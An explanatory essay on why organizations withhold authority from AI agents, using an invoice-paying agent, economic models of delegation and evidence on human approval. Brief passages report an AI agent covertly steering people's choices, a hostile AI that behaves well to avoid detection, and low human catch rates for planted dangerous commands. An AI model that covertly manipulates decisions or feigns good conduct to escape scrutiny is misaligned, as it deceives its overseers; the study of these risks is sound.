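# Organizational barriers to delegating real authority to AI agents

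## What it means to give an AI agent real authority

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending payments or changing files, over many steps. Agents can now do much of the work that firms and governments pay people to do, but organizations often do not let them finish it alone. A manager may have to approve each step, the agent may have no login for a system it needs, or a purchasing rule or statute may block it. The harm these barriers cause and the harm they prevent both depend on what an organization hands over when it delegates a task to an agent.

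### Tools and credentials

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and compares two current company definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Tools are the natural place to start for questions of authority, because a system acts through them, for example by making a payment, deleting a file or emailing a customer.

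A tool is a function that the agent can call. The language model at the agent's core produces only text, so the software around it supplies a list of functions and the inputs each one takes. When the model writes a request in the expected format, the software runs the function and returns the result as text. The model processes the result and writes the next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. How well an agent performs depends heavily on the surrounding software. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on the same tasks, and one completed none of them, largely because the software serving it could not read the format of its requests.

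The receiving system must also accept the request, which usually requires the agent to have credentials, such as a password, a digital key or its own user account. Credentials determine the agent's permission scope, which is the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. A company can give the same model a key that only lets it read the ledger or one that lets it move money out of the bank. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues more generally that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a crude one that runs calculations unattended all day has a lot.

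### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an AI agent its accounts-payable work, where the steps are familiar and mistakes cost money. The agent reads each emailed invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records, finds the purchase order, checks that the goods came, and pays. Accountants call the comparison of invoice, order and delivery receipt a three-way match. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions and information that agents work from, gives the example of a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. One database query returned an approved supplier with a low risk rating, and another found a purchase order for the same amount.

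*Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a Microsoft agent that watches a mailbox, reads incoming invoices and shows drafts to a supervisor. The agent stops and asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier, and Microsoft requires a person's approval before it creates a new supplier record. Microsoft is the developer, the organization that builds the agent. It lets the deployer, the organization that uses the agent, choose which steps the agent performs and which permissions it holds.

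### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four are probably enough for an organization deciding what to permit, because the levels differ mainly in what a person must do before a payment goes through.

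| Degree | What the invoice agent does | What a person does | Access the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Reports that an invoice matches its order | Enters and sends the payment | Reading invoices and orders |
| Prepares an action for approval | Fills in the payment and places it in a queue | Accepts or rejects each payment | Reading, plus writing drafts |
| Acts within limits | Pays matched invoices below a ceiling | Sets the ceiling, handles exceptions, checks afterwards | Sending payments up to the ceiling |
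| Chooses its own intermediate goals and acts on them | Works out how to keep suppliers paid and costs down, and does it | Sets the overall aim, watches, can stop the agent | Payments, email, perhaps contracts |

When the agent only suggests a payment, an error has no effect unless the clerk repeats it. When the agent prepares the payment, the clerk has less to type, but a check is lost because entering an amount by hand requires looking at it. Microsoft's agent, which produces drafts for review, mostly has this degree of authority. Per-action approval means that a person must accept every proposed action before the agent carries it out.

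Once the agent acts within limits, it holds payment rights itself, and people set the rule for payments instead of deciding on each invoice. That rule is hard to write. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need a signature. The size of a payment is only a rough guide, because a $900 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday may deserve more attention than a $40,000 payment to a landlord. Reversibility is another guide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade or sending an email outside the firm, than on drafting the same email.

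An agent that chooses its own intermediate goals starts from a much vaguer instruction, such as to keep suppliers paid on time and reduce purchasing costs. It might offer early payment in return for discounts, hold back one supplier's money to preserve cash, or start looking for a replacement supplier, though nobody listed these steps in advance. Tomašev and colleagues describe the far end of this range as agents that can pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks and permissions. At the most autonomous level that Feng and colleagues describe, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. A company could stop well short of that and keep a spending cap, which would limit the damage but would not help anyone predict what the agent would attempt next.

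An agent can have different degrees of authority for different actions, so no single degree describes the agent as a whole. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action, so an actor may have permission to propose, execute, approve or stop something without having the other permissions. The invoice agent might pay small bills on its own, prepare large ones for a signature, and only make suggestions about new suppliers.

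### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognized right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. In its human examples, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects. The paper's formal model explains this by the superior's lack of information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the alternatives does better to accept the proposal than to risk picking something worse, at least when their goals don't differ much.

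A manager can lose real authority to an invoice agent, as she can to a human subordinate, while keeping her formal authority. If the agent sends a finance manager 400 prepared payments a day and she has one hour to review them, she has nine seconds for each. She sees a supplier, an amount and a green mark for a successful match, and she clicks. Her job description hasn't changed, she can still refuse any payment, and an auditor will find her name on every one. But in practice, the bank sends out whatever payments the agent put in the queue.

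Delegation can be partial. A manager who ignores routine payments but opens every one with new bank details keeps some control, probably where it matters most. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a demanding standard for meaningful approval. The approver must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise, she may have to answer for outcomes over which she had no real control.

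Managers can lose real authority even when they are not under time pressure. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system can acquire it by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the sign-off. Some experimental evidence supports this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite a recent Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had a covert assignment to favor. They give no figure for how often people would have chosen that option anyway, so the result does not show how many decisions the agent changed.

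Formal and real authority can also be held by different people before any agent arrives. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer-goods company that sets up an agent to pre-approve discount requests and bases the agent's permissions on the documented list of roles. In practice, the company relies on the judgment of someone who has no formal role in the system. The agent would comply with written policy but bypass the person who actually decides. Most people who have worked in a large office will recognize this example, and it suggests that delegation can remove real authority from people who don't appear on any organizational chart.

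An agent's formal authority is a poor measure of how much it controls. An agent that may pay bills under $500 on its own has less influence over a firm's money than one that needs a manager's signature for every large payment, if the manager signs without reading.

### Capability, unreliability and the barriers

In late 2026, AI agents can do long and difficult work. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. They also report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. Zhu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best two completed 22 of 24 everyday, office and technical tasks.

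Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that agents could handle and the autonomy that people give them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) bases its claim that this gap exists on the company's own coding agent, whose longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. This indicates that capability is not the only thing that determines how quickly autonomy grows, although the evidence covers only one product, which is mostly for programmers, and comes from the company that sells it.

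A capable agent can still be unreliable, though, and some of the caution about agents is about errors. Zhu and colleagues repeated twelve of their tasks, but had the system return an unclear reply the first time the agent tried to change something. In half of the runs, the change had not gone through. An invoice agent would face the same problem if the bank's system timed out during a transfer, since trying again might pay the supplier twice and moving on might leave the supplier unpaid. Across all fifteen models, agents completed the task in 67 of 180 runs when the change had taken effect and in only 14 of 180 when it had not. In most of the runs with an unclear reply, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again.

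Organizational barriers are the ones that would remain even if the agent never made a mistake. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) states the principle that evidence may support an action without giving the system permission to take it. Four barriers mostly pass this test.

- Human approval requires a person to accept an agent's action, or certain kinds of action, before it takes effect.
- Permissions and audit trails confine the agent to certain systems and require a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on whose authority.
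- Procurement rules make an organization complete security, contract and authorization reviews before it may buy or run an agent at all.
- Legal responsibility reserves some decisions for people and determines whether the developer, the deployer or someone else pays when an agent causes harm.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, thinks obstacles like these are harder than technical ones. He ranks five challenges in deploying an agent. The two easiest, explaining the task and making sure the agent attempts it, are technical. The hardest is getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to permit what the agent does. He expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their technical capability, perhaps by many years.

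Organizational barriers and agent unreliability are not perfectly separate. In the $45,000 example from *TRACE*, company policy required a procurement review above $25,000, but the written procedure still used an older, higher threshold. The supplier's record carried a flag calling for review and the order showed procurement approval as pending, but the agent overlooked both. A more careful agent would have caught the flag, though it would not have needed to if the company had updated its procedure. Unreliability is also one of the reasons organizations put up barriers. Those barriers ought to loosen as errors become rarer, but a statute that reserves a decision for a person will stay in place unless it is changed.

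People who study these barriers disagree about their effect. One view is that friction, meaning any rule, step or cost that delays or limits what an agent may do, is useful because it gives people time to build oversight. While a manager still approves each payment, the company can learn which payments go wrong and develop ways of monitoring the agent, and courts and insurers can work out who pays for a bad one. The delay helps only if somebody uses the time to do this work.

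The rival claim is that friction causes displacement, in which workers move a task to a less supervised channel because the approved one is slow or closed. Much of this would be shadow AI, or AI used for work without the employer's approval. Bryan observes that workers can try a chatbot whatever the IT department says, whereas the most productive uses of agents require the organization to change. Displacement might therefore be less of a worry for agents than for chatbots, but it is still possible. For example, a clerk tired of waiting for the approved invoice agent can let an agent in her web browser work under her own login, and the payment records will then show her name. Both claims could hold for different tasks in the same firm.

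## Why an organization may withhold authority from a capable agent

An organization can have sound reasons not to let an AI agent make a decision, even one it would usually make well. Economists worked out several of these reasons decades ago for human subordinates. In their models, the value of the right to overrule a subordinate depends heavily on how often the superior knows enough to use it.

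### What the right to overrule is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. Economists call them the principal and the agent, but "manager" and "subordinate" avoid confusion with AI agents. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick blindly. The manager has probability E of learning what every project would pay, and the subordinate has probability e. The manager's favorite project pays her B. The subordinate's favorite pays the manager αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their goals agree.

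Suppose the manager keeps formal authority. With probability E she is informed and takes her favorite. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who proposes his own favorite if he is informed, and she accepts because αB is better than nothing. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If she delegates, the subordinate picks his favorite whenever he is informed. She gets her own choice only when she has learned something and he hasn't, because he then takes her suggestion. Her expected payoff is:

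eαB + (1 − e)EB

Keeping authority is worth eE(1 − α)B more to the manager than delegating it. Authority changes the outcome only when she and her subordinate are both informed, which happens with probability eE. If she has delegated in that case, she loses (1 − α)B, the difference between what her favorite project and his are worth to her.

With B = 100, α = 0.9 and e = 0.8, the subordinate is well informed and mostly wants what the manager wants. If the manager is informed 30% of the time, she gets 80.4 by keeping authority and 78 by delegating. If she is informed 5% of the time, she gets 73.4 by keeping authority and 73 by delegating. She then loses only 0.4 by delegating, because a manager who rarely looks has little control to give up. Letting E drop from 0.3 to 0.05 while keeping authority lowers her payoff by 7, far more than the 2.4 she would have lost by delegating at E = 0.3.

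The formula leaves out the loss from waiting for a signature. If each wait causes a loss of 1, keeping authority is worthwhile only when eE(1 − α)B exceeds 1, which in this example means the manager must be independently informed on more than one decision in eight. The finance manager with nine seconds per payment may well be informed less often than that.

The manager also has less reason to look for herself when her subordinate is better. When she holds authority, each extra percentage point of E is worth 0.28 in the example, but only about 0.10 if e and α both rise to 0.95. A manager can therefore have sensible reasons to start signing without reading, and per-action approval of a good agent will tend to become a formality unless something else makes her look.

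### What changes when the subordinate is software

The expression eE(1 − α)B can never be negative, so it cannot explain why a manager would delegate. Aghion and Tirole argue that managers delegate because a subordinate tries harder when nobody can overrule him, since he gets to use what he learns. In the example with E at 0.3, the manager would break even on delegation if it raised the subordinate's chance of finding a good project from 0.80 to 0.84, a small increase to expect from a motivated employee.

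An AI agent's chance of finding the right answer depends on the model, the data it can read, its tools and the computing time the firm buys. A firm can improve all of these and still keep the final decision, and the agent doesn't work harder if its manager promises not to interfere.

Other benefits of delegation also disappear when the agent is software. Firms let employees control some decisions partly because employees value the control and will accept lower pay for it, an inducement software doesn't need. Aghion and Tirole also find that the best span of control leaves a manager overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss has too many of them to meddle. A manager with too many AI agents loses control without gaining that initiative. The right number of agents per supervisor probably varies a good deal by task, and Tomašev and colleagues note that critical work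 may call for closer oversight at a higher cost.

The remaining benefit of delegation is that it saves people's time and reduces delay. These savings can be very large, and they make up most of the economic case for AI agents. But they justify letting an agent act only where checking its work isn't worth the time and delay, which is a narrower conclusion than the one economists reached for human employees.

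The model also assumes that an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing. AI agents are less dependable. Zhu and colleagues found that agents that received an unclear reply mostly failed to establish what had happened. Suppose an uninformed agent proposes a bad project that loses 100, and only an informed manager with authority can stop it. With the earlier numbers, authority is then worth 14.4 instead of 2.4 when she is informed 30% of the time, and 2.4 instead of 0.4 when she is informed 5% of the time. An agent that reliably said "I don't know" would remove most of this extra value, even if it found the right answer no more often.

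A manager who knows little can still use her authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where she approves nothing until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not harmful. This works if she can verify the proof easily. For an invoice agent, the proof might be a bank's confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier, which she can check without knowing anything else about the purchase.

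They also describe a middle course, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the manager reverses the decision afterwards if the loss exceeds the cost of reversal. A firm could use this for overpayments to a regular supplier, who will credit the next invoice, but it offers little protection against a transfer to a thief.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption for AI is that the manager knows α. She has some idea of what a colleague wants, but an AI agent's goals may be unclear even to its developer. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI that aims either to help or to hurt the person relying on it, who can't tell which. It examines how to structure the AI's information and discretion to limit the damage if the AI is hostile. It contrasts this approach with an earlier model that relies on testing, in which misaligned systems either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid detection.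 A firm that considers the possibility of a hostile AI may withhold authority even from an agent with an excellent record, because a misaligned agent would also try to produce one.

This caution can go too far. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires total trust in the agent's beliefs and close to perfect alignment. Few human relationships meet that standard, yet people still entrust their savings to financial advisers, whose interest in fees conflicts with their own. For a particular set of decisions, a capable agent with somewhat different goals can do better than a perfectly aligned agent that can achieve less. This is a reason to grant authority task by task, based on what the agent is expected to do with each task.

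A firm that dislikes an employee's priorities can retrain him, change his bonus or hire someone else. When it rents a commercial model, it can write instructions, but the vendor has already trained in some of the model's priorities. Park calls this stacked delegation. He tested four models, including one in versions from before and after its alignment training. His tests included twenty business decisions with two options each, where the context gave a legitimate reason to change the recommendation. The version with alignment training was substantially less able to change it. This rigidity is useful if the trained priority is honesty but awkward if the model weighs customers against suppliers in an unusual way, and the deploying firm can't adjust it in either case.

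### Asking for advice or giving up control

A manager who lacks information could also ask the agent what it knows and then decide for herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares this with delegation and finds that she should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Asking loses information because an expert with different goals shades his advice and the manager, expecting this, discounts it. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, describe the choice as one between an unbiased but noisy decision and a biased but informed one.

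A numerical example shows how strong the case for delegation can be. Suppose the right decision for a manager is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, such as the share of next year's supplies to order in advance. Her loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the right one, and the expert always wants 0.1 more than she does. If she delegates, she loses 0.01 every time. If she decides without advice, she picks 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. If she asks for advice, the most she can credibly learn is whether the right number is above or below 0.3, and her average loss is 0.031. She does much better by delegating, even though she knows the expert will order too much.

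She can do slightly better still by setting a ceiling. Foerster and Habermacher restate the standard result that, in this setting, the expert should have free choice up to 1 minus his bias, here 0.9. The ceiling reduces her loss from 0.010 to about 0.0087. Once the bias reaches 0.5, she should allow no discretion and fix the decision at 0.5. A spending limit on an invoice agent follows the same logic, provided the firm knows which way the agent is biased. If the agent might err in either direction, or its errors are unrelated to the amount, the ceiling mainly limits the damage.

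Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme. This suggests that requiring approval for each action can do harm. The result assumes that the expert anticipates the veto and adjusts his proposals. Some AI agents may do this, particularly if their training rewarded proposals that people accepted. If an agent reports the same findings no matter who decides, the firm can use its information and still keep control, though the manager has to spend time on the decisions.

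Later work weakens the case for delegation when the expert is not fully informed. Foerster and Habermacher cite two studies in which asking such an expert for advice can beat delegating to him. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, model an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves his own goals and acts on it, while one who must persuade somebody else has reason to learn things that are useful to both of them. The developer and the deployer largely determine what an AI agent looks up, so this argument applies only to the extent that the agent directs its own research, as the most autonomous agents do.

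### Keeping people attentive

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show that a firm may also keep a person in charge to motivate her to learn. In their model, a firm can assign a decision to an AI or to an employee. The AI's choices may match the firm's interests better, but the employee can, with effort, learn things the AI doesn't know. She has little reason to make that effort if the AI will decide regardless of what she learns. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on this research (2020) compares the danger to people falling asleep at the wheel.

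Suppose an AI agent alone codes 85% of unusual invoices correctly and a clerk alone codes 80%. When the clerk has the final say, she phones suppliers, uses the agent's suggestion if she learns nothing, and gets 90% right. When the agent has the final say, she stops phoning and accuracy drops to 85%. The firm should leave the decision with the clerk, even though the agent alone is more accurate than she is alone. The advantage of doing so disappears if the agent alone gets more than 90% right, or if the clerk approves its suggestions without checking them.

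In Aghion and Tirole's model, the main argument for delegating to a subordinate is that people put in more effort when they have authority. When the subordinate is an AI agent, only the effort of the people around it is at stake, so the same effect becomes a reason to withhold authority from the agent. Athey, Bryan and Gans also show that a firm that wants effort from its employee may invest less in making the AI reliable. To an outsider, this would look like simple reluctance to adopt better technology.

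The argument holds only if the employee's knowledge adds something and she believes that her decision counts. A reviewer who must clear 400 payments a day has formal authority but no time to learn anything, so the argument gives the firm no reason to keep her in that role. Field measurements of how often reviewers catch errors would show which situation is more common.

### When delegation pays the worker and harms the employer

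Employees also decide for themselves how much of their work to hand to an AI system, and their interests differ from their employer's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses the probability d of giving a task to the AI and the effort s she spends checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The task succeeds with probability:

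(1 − d)p + dq + d(1 − q)φp

Here p is the worker's own chance of success, q is the AI's, and φ is the chance that she detects an AI error, which rises with her effort. Her burden is the effort of doing the task by hand, checking the AI's output and redoing whatever she finds wrong. Running the AI costs almost nothing. The employer gains more from success than she does, loses more from failure, and bears only part of her burden.

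For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, so she does best to delegate either everything or nothing, and a tiny change in her circumstances can switch her from one to the other. The model produces three patterns of work: doing the task by hand, delegating without checks, and delegating with checks. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, failure reduces their payoffs by 6 and 12, and the employer counts 30% of the worker's effort costs. If the worker's effort cost of doing the task by hand is 2.5, the payoffs are as follows.

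| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, catching about 58% of AI errors | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will choose to check the AI's work, and everyone gains. If she is bad at it, checking isn't worth her effort, so she delegates without checking. She then gains 1.1 and her employer loses 1.85. She makes this choice knowing exactly how often the AI fails, not because she is lazy or overconfident.

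The poor checker switches to delegation when doing the task by hand costs her 1.4, which equals her loss from the ten-point drop in success. As the cost passes that figure, she goes from doing everything herself to delegating everything, so her success rate falls at once from 75% to 65%. A firm with many workers would probably see a smoother change, because each worker would switch at a different cost. Huang and colleagues also find that a rising cost of heavier delegation leads to partial delegation and a more gradual transition, though the conflict between worker and employer persists.

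A better AI can leave the employer worse off. A worker who is poor at checking the AI's output, and for whom doing the task by hand takes an effort of only 1.0, keeps doing it herself when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she delegates without checking, and her employer loses 1.0 because she succeeded 75% of the time on her own.

An employer that can't tell good checkers from bad ones might reasonably forbid delegation. With the payoffs in the table, the employer gains from allowing it only if at least slightly more than half of the workers are good checkers. A ban gives up the gains from those good checkers, and some workers may ignore it and use unapproved tools. Huang and colleagues find that directly rewarding verification shifts more workers toward checked delegation, but the employer has to be able to observe the verification. The employer can easily see that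 a worker clicked "approve" but can learn very little from the click about how carefully the worker checked.

The evidence behind the model is still slight. Huang and colleagues fit it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases, and defined success as matching the experts on all fourteen conditions. With the AI's output, the clinician's success rate fell from 44.7% to 39.5%, and average time per case fell by about a third. The AI alone succeeded on 36.8% of cases. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but the drop in success is a difference of two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to estimate the model.

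The harmful case also requires that the AI succeed less often than the worker would. Once the AI does better, unchecked delegation is better than manual work for both worker and employer, and their only remaining conflict is that the worker checks less than the employer would like. The argument for forbidding delegation therefore weakens as agents outperform more of the people who use them. Employers may still have reason to pay people to check, particularly where a few errors do far more harm than the rest. The basic model omits this possibility because it treats all failures as equal.

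### Inertia, blame and job protection

All of these explanations assume that somebody in the organization has weighed the costs and benefits. Many people who work in organizations would suggest less flattering ones. An approval step may survive because nobody has reviewed it since the firm used paper checks. A manager may refuse to let an agent act because she would take the blame for its mistakes. A department may insist on human review because providing that review is its job.

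Blame can block delegation even when everybody agrees on the error rates. Suppose a clerk gets 3% of payments wrong and an agent gets 2% wrong, with similar consequences. The firm should prefer the agent. But if the manager's superiors blame her twice as much for an agent's error as for a clerk's, the agent's 2% error rate brings her as much blame as a 4% rate from a clerk would, so she will keep the clerk. Huang and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a worker delegates too much because she bears too little of the loss from failure.

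Some delay in delegating authority is necessary, even if it looks like inertia. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that a firm can't safely delegate a decision to an agent while the firm's records and practices conflict about who makes that decision. The agent follows whichever version the firm used to configure it and has no built-in way to detect the conflict. Finding out who really makes the decision takes time, and the people involved may not want the answer written down.

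The explanations make different predictions. If an approval step exists for control, it should be most common where the stakes are high, where the agent's goals or errors are a real concern, and where the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. Control would not easily explain a step in which a reviewer approves small, routine payments and never rejects any. A low rejection rate does not settle the matter by itself, because a good agent would also produce one. The firm could add known errors to the queue and see whether the reviewer stops them.

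Caution should also respond to evidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models authority as the weight a firm gives an AI's recommendation when averaging it with that of an independently validated process. The firm adjusts the weight as it learns how reliable the AI is. In simulations, this policy scored higher than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality stayed poor, a simple rule that pulled decisions back toward the validated process did better. Averaging suits investment portfolios better than decisions such as whether to pay an invoice, but a firm can still raise an agent's payment limit from $500 to $2,000 after six months of good results. If the limit hasn't changed after years of good results, and nobody can say what result would change it, the reason is more likely inertia than caution.

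Distinguishing fear of blame from caution would require changing who answers for mistakes without changing the firm's own exposure. For example, a chief financial officer could sign a general authorization that relieves individual managers of responsibility for the agent's errors. The error rate and the firm's expected legal costs would stay the same, so a sudden increase in delegation would suggest that managers had been withholding authority to avoid blame. To test whether employees are protecting their jobs, a study could compare departments that use the same agent for the same task, some short of staff and others facing cuts. If only the departments facing cuts insisted on human review, the risk of errors would be a poor explanation.

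The argument of Athey, Bryan and Gans needs to be tested by measuring effort. A firm could give the agent the final say in a random half of its offices and measure whether clerks there stop phoning suppliers and whether accuracy falls as a result. If the clerks' effort stayed the same, this reason for keeping a person in charge would not hold, at least for that task.

Little such evidence exists so far. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and technology at work and found that only 14 dealt directly with who holds decision authority, compared with 87 on workers' psychological and social conditions. The explanations can also apply to the same rule at different times. A firm might introduce an approval step out of justified caution, then keep it after the agent has improved because nobody is responsible for removing it. By then, several employees'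 jobs may depend on it.

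## Human approval of an agent's actions

A person who must approve an agent's actions can stop a bad one before it takes effect, but she also spends time reviewing all the good ones. Whether the review is worth the time depends largely on how many of the bad actions she notices, which researchers have begun to measure.

### The steps in an approval chain

A firm can put an agent's requests through the approval chain it already uses for its clerks. Suppose the invoice agent has a $12,000 bill to pay. It submits a request with the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account and the supporting documents. The payment software first compares the amount with a set of spending limits. The agent may pay bills of up to $500 alone, a department manager can approve up to $10,000, and anything larger also needs the finance director's approval. The limits have to cover the total paid to a supplier over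 some period as well as each payment. Otherwise a $900 bill could go through without a manager's approval as two payments of $450, perhaps only because the supplier sent two invoices for one job.

The software then applies separation of duties, the rule that no one may control a payment from start to finish, so whoever prepares a payment may not approve it. Theft then requires an accomplice, and a second person can catch honest mistakes. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses this as an example of two steps that an institution may allow separately but forbid the same party to combine. An agent that prepares payments therefore shouldn't approve them. Having a second agent built on the same model approve them may add little protection, since both could make the same mistake.

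Next, the request reaches the manager, who escalates it if it exceeds her authority or if something looks odd, such as bank details that changed last week. Escalation usually means asking someone more senior, though the warehouse supervisor may know better than the finance director whether the goods arrived.

When the approver accepts or refuses a payment, the software records her name, the time and the exact payment details. If the agent could change the account number afterwards, she would have approved a payment she never saw. Some platforms also let her amend the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person confirm the proposed action as it stands, or take back control to change its details or add context.

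The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. After a timeout of, say, 24 hours, the software could cancel the request, pass it to a deputy or send the payment anyway. Cancelling may mean a late fee. Sending it anyway means that payments go out without review while the manager is on vacation. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the major agent platforms have converged on a rule that the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision, which excludes automatic approval.

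If a firm makes 2,000 payments a day and each needs two minutes of review, review takes about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. (These figures are illustrative, as are the ones in the next few paragraphs.) Requiring a second signature on every payment would double the load. Because an agent can prepare payments much faster than clerks can, the queue may also grow while the number of reviewers stays the same.

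### When a review pays for itself

A review saves money on average when:

dpL > c

Here p is the share of actions that are wrong, L is the average loss from a wrong one, d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of reviewing one action.

Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, each error loses $5,000, and reviewing a payment costs $20. Without review, errors cost the firm an average of $50 per payment, so a reviewer must catch 40% of them for the firm to break even. A reviewer who catches 80% saves $40 per payment, for a net gain of $20, while one who catches 13.6% saves only $6.80, for a net loss of $13.20.

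At $60 an hour, the $20 review in this example is a careful one that takes an employee twenty minutes. A two-minute review would cost $2 and would be worthwhile even if it caught only 13.6% of errors. The careful review is still better if it catches 80%, with a net gain of $20 per payment compared with $4.80 for the short one. But carefully reviewing 2,000 payments a day would take more than eighty full-time employees.

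The test omits good payments that the reviewer blocks by mistake. If she blocks a share f of good payments and each mistake costs W to sort out, the right-hand side becomes c + f(1 − p)W. The test also omits the value of what the firm learns from the errors she finds.

Review becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong payments and each uncaught one loses $5,000, a $20 review costs more than it saves once fewer than 0.5% of payments are wrong. The same calculation supports spending limits, because a larger possible loss justifies review at a lower error rate. However, the amount of a payment is only a rough guide to the possible loss.

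US government agencies have used a similar test for decades. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), a letter from Congress's audit agency to a Defense Department payment office, describes it. An agency compares the cost of examining every voucher, or payment claim, with the cost of examining a sample plus the expected losses from errors in the rest. This comparison leaves out errors that examiners miss in the vouchers they examine, so it effectively sets d to 1. In the example above, it would favor examining every payment, because $50 exceeds $20, even if examiners caught only 13.6% of errors.

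The defense office handled about 78,000 vouchers a month. Software processed 35,000 of them automatically, and about 120 examiners and supervisors reviewed the other 43,000, or roughly 17 each per working day. A small separate team rechecked about 1,500 vouchers a month and found mistakes in 13.4% of them. Over ten months, these mistakes included about $4.8 million in overpayments, or about $320 per voucher rechecked. A review that finds this much very probably pays for itself. But the team used its judgment to choose which vouchers to recheck, so its results could not be used to estimate the error rate among the rest.

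The office asked to examine only a sample of its automated vouchers and of its manual vouchers below $500,000, when the usual ceiling for sampling was $2,500. GAO refused, partly because the office seemed to have based the new ceiling on the number of staff available, with too little attention to acceptable risk. The U.S. Code's *Title 31 Money and Finance* lets agencies use sampling when they expect it to save money, and it protects officials who act in good faith from liability for vouchers left out of the sample. Without that protection, an official who is personally liable for bad payments has reason to want every voucher examined, even when sampling is expected to save money.

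### How many bad actions reviewers catch

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which examines each proposed action and blocks those that look risky, stopped 89% of the same commands.

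The task was artificial, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. A programmer working on her employer's customer database would probably check commands more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already answered fifty prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Even so, the overall catch rate would have to almost triple to reach the break-even point in the payment example.

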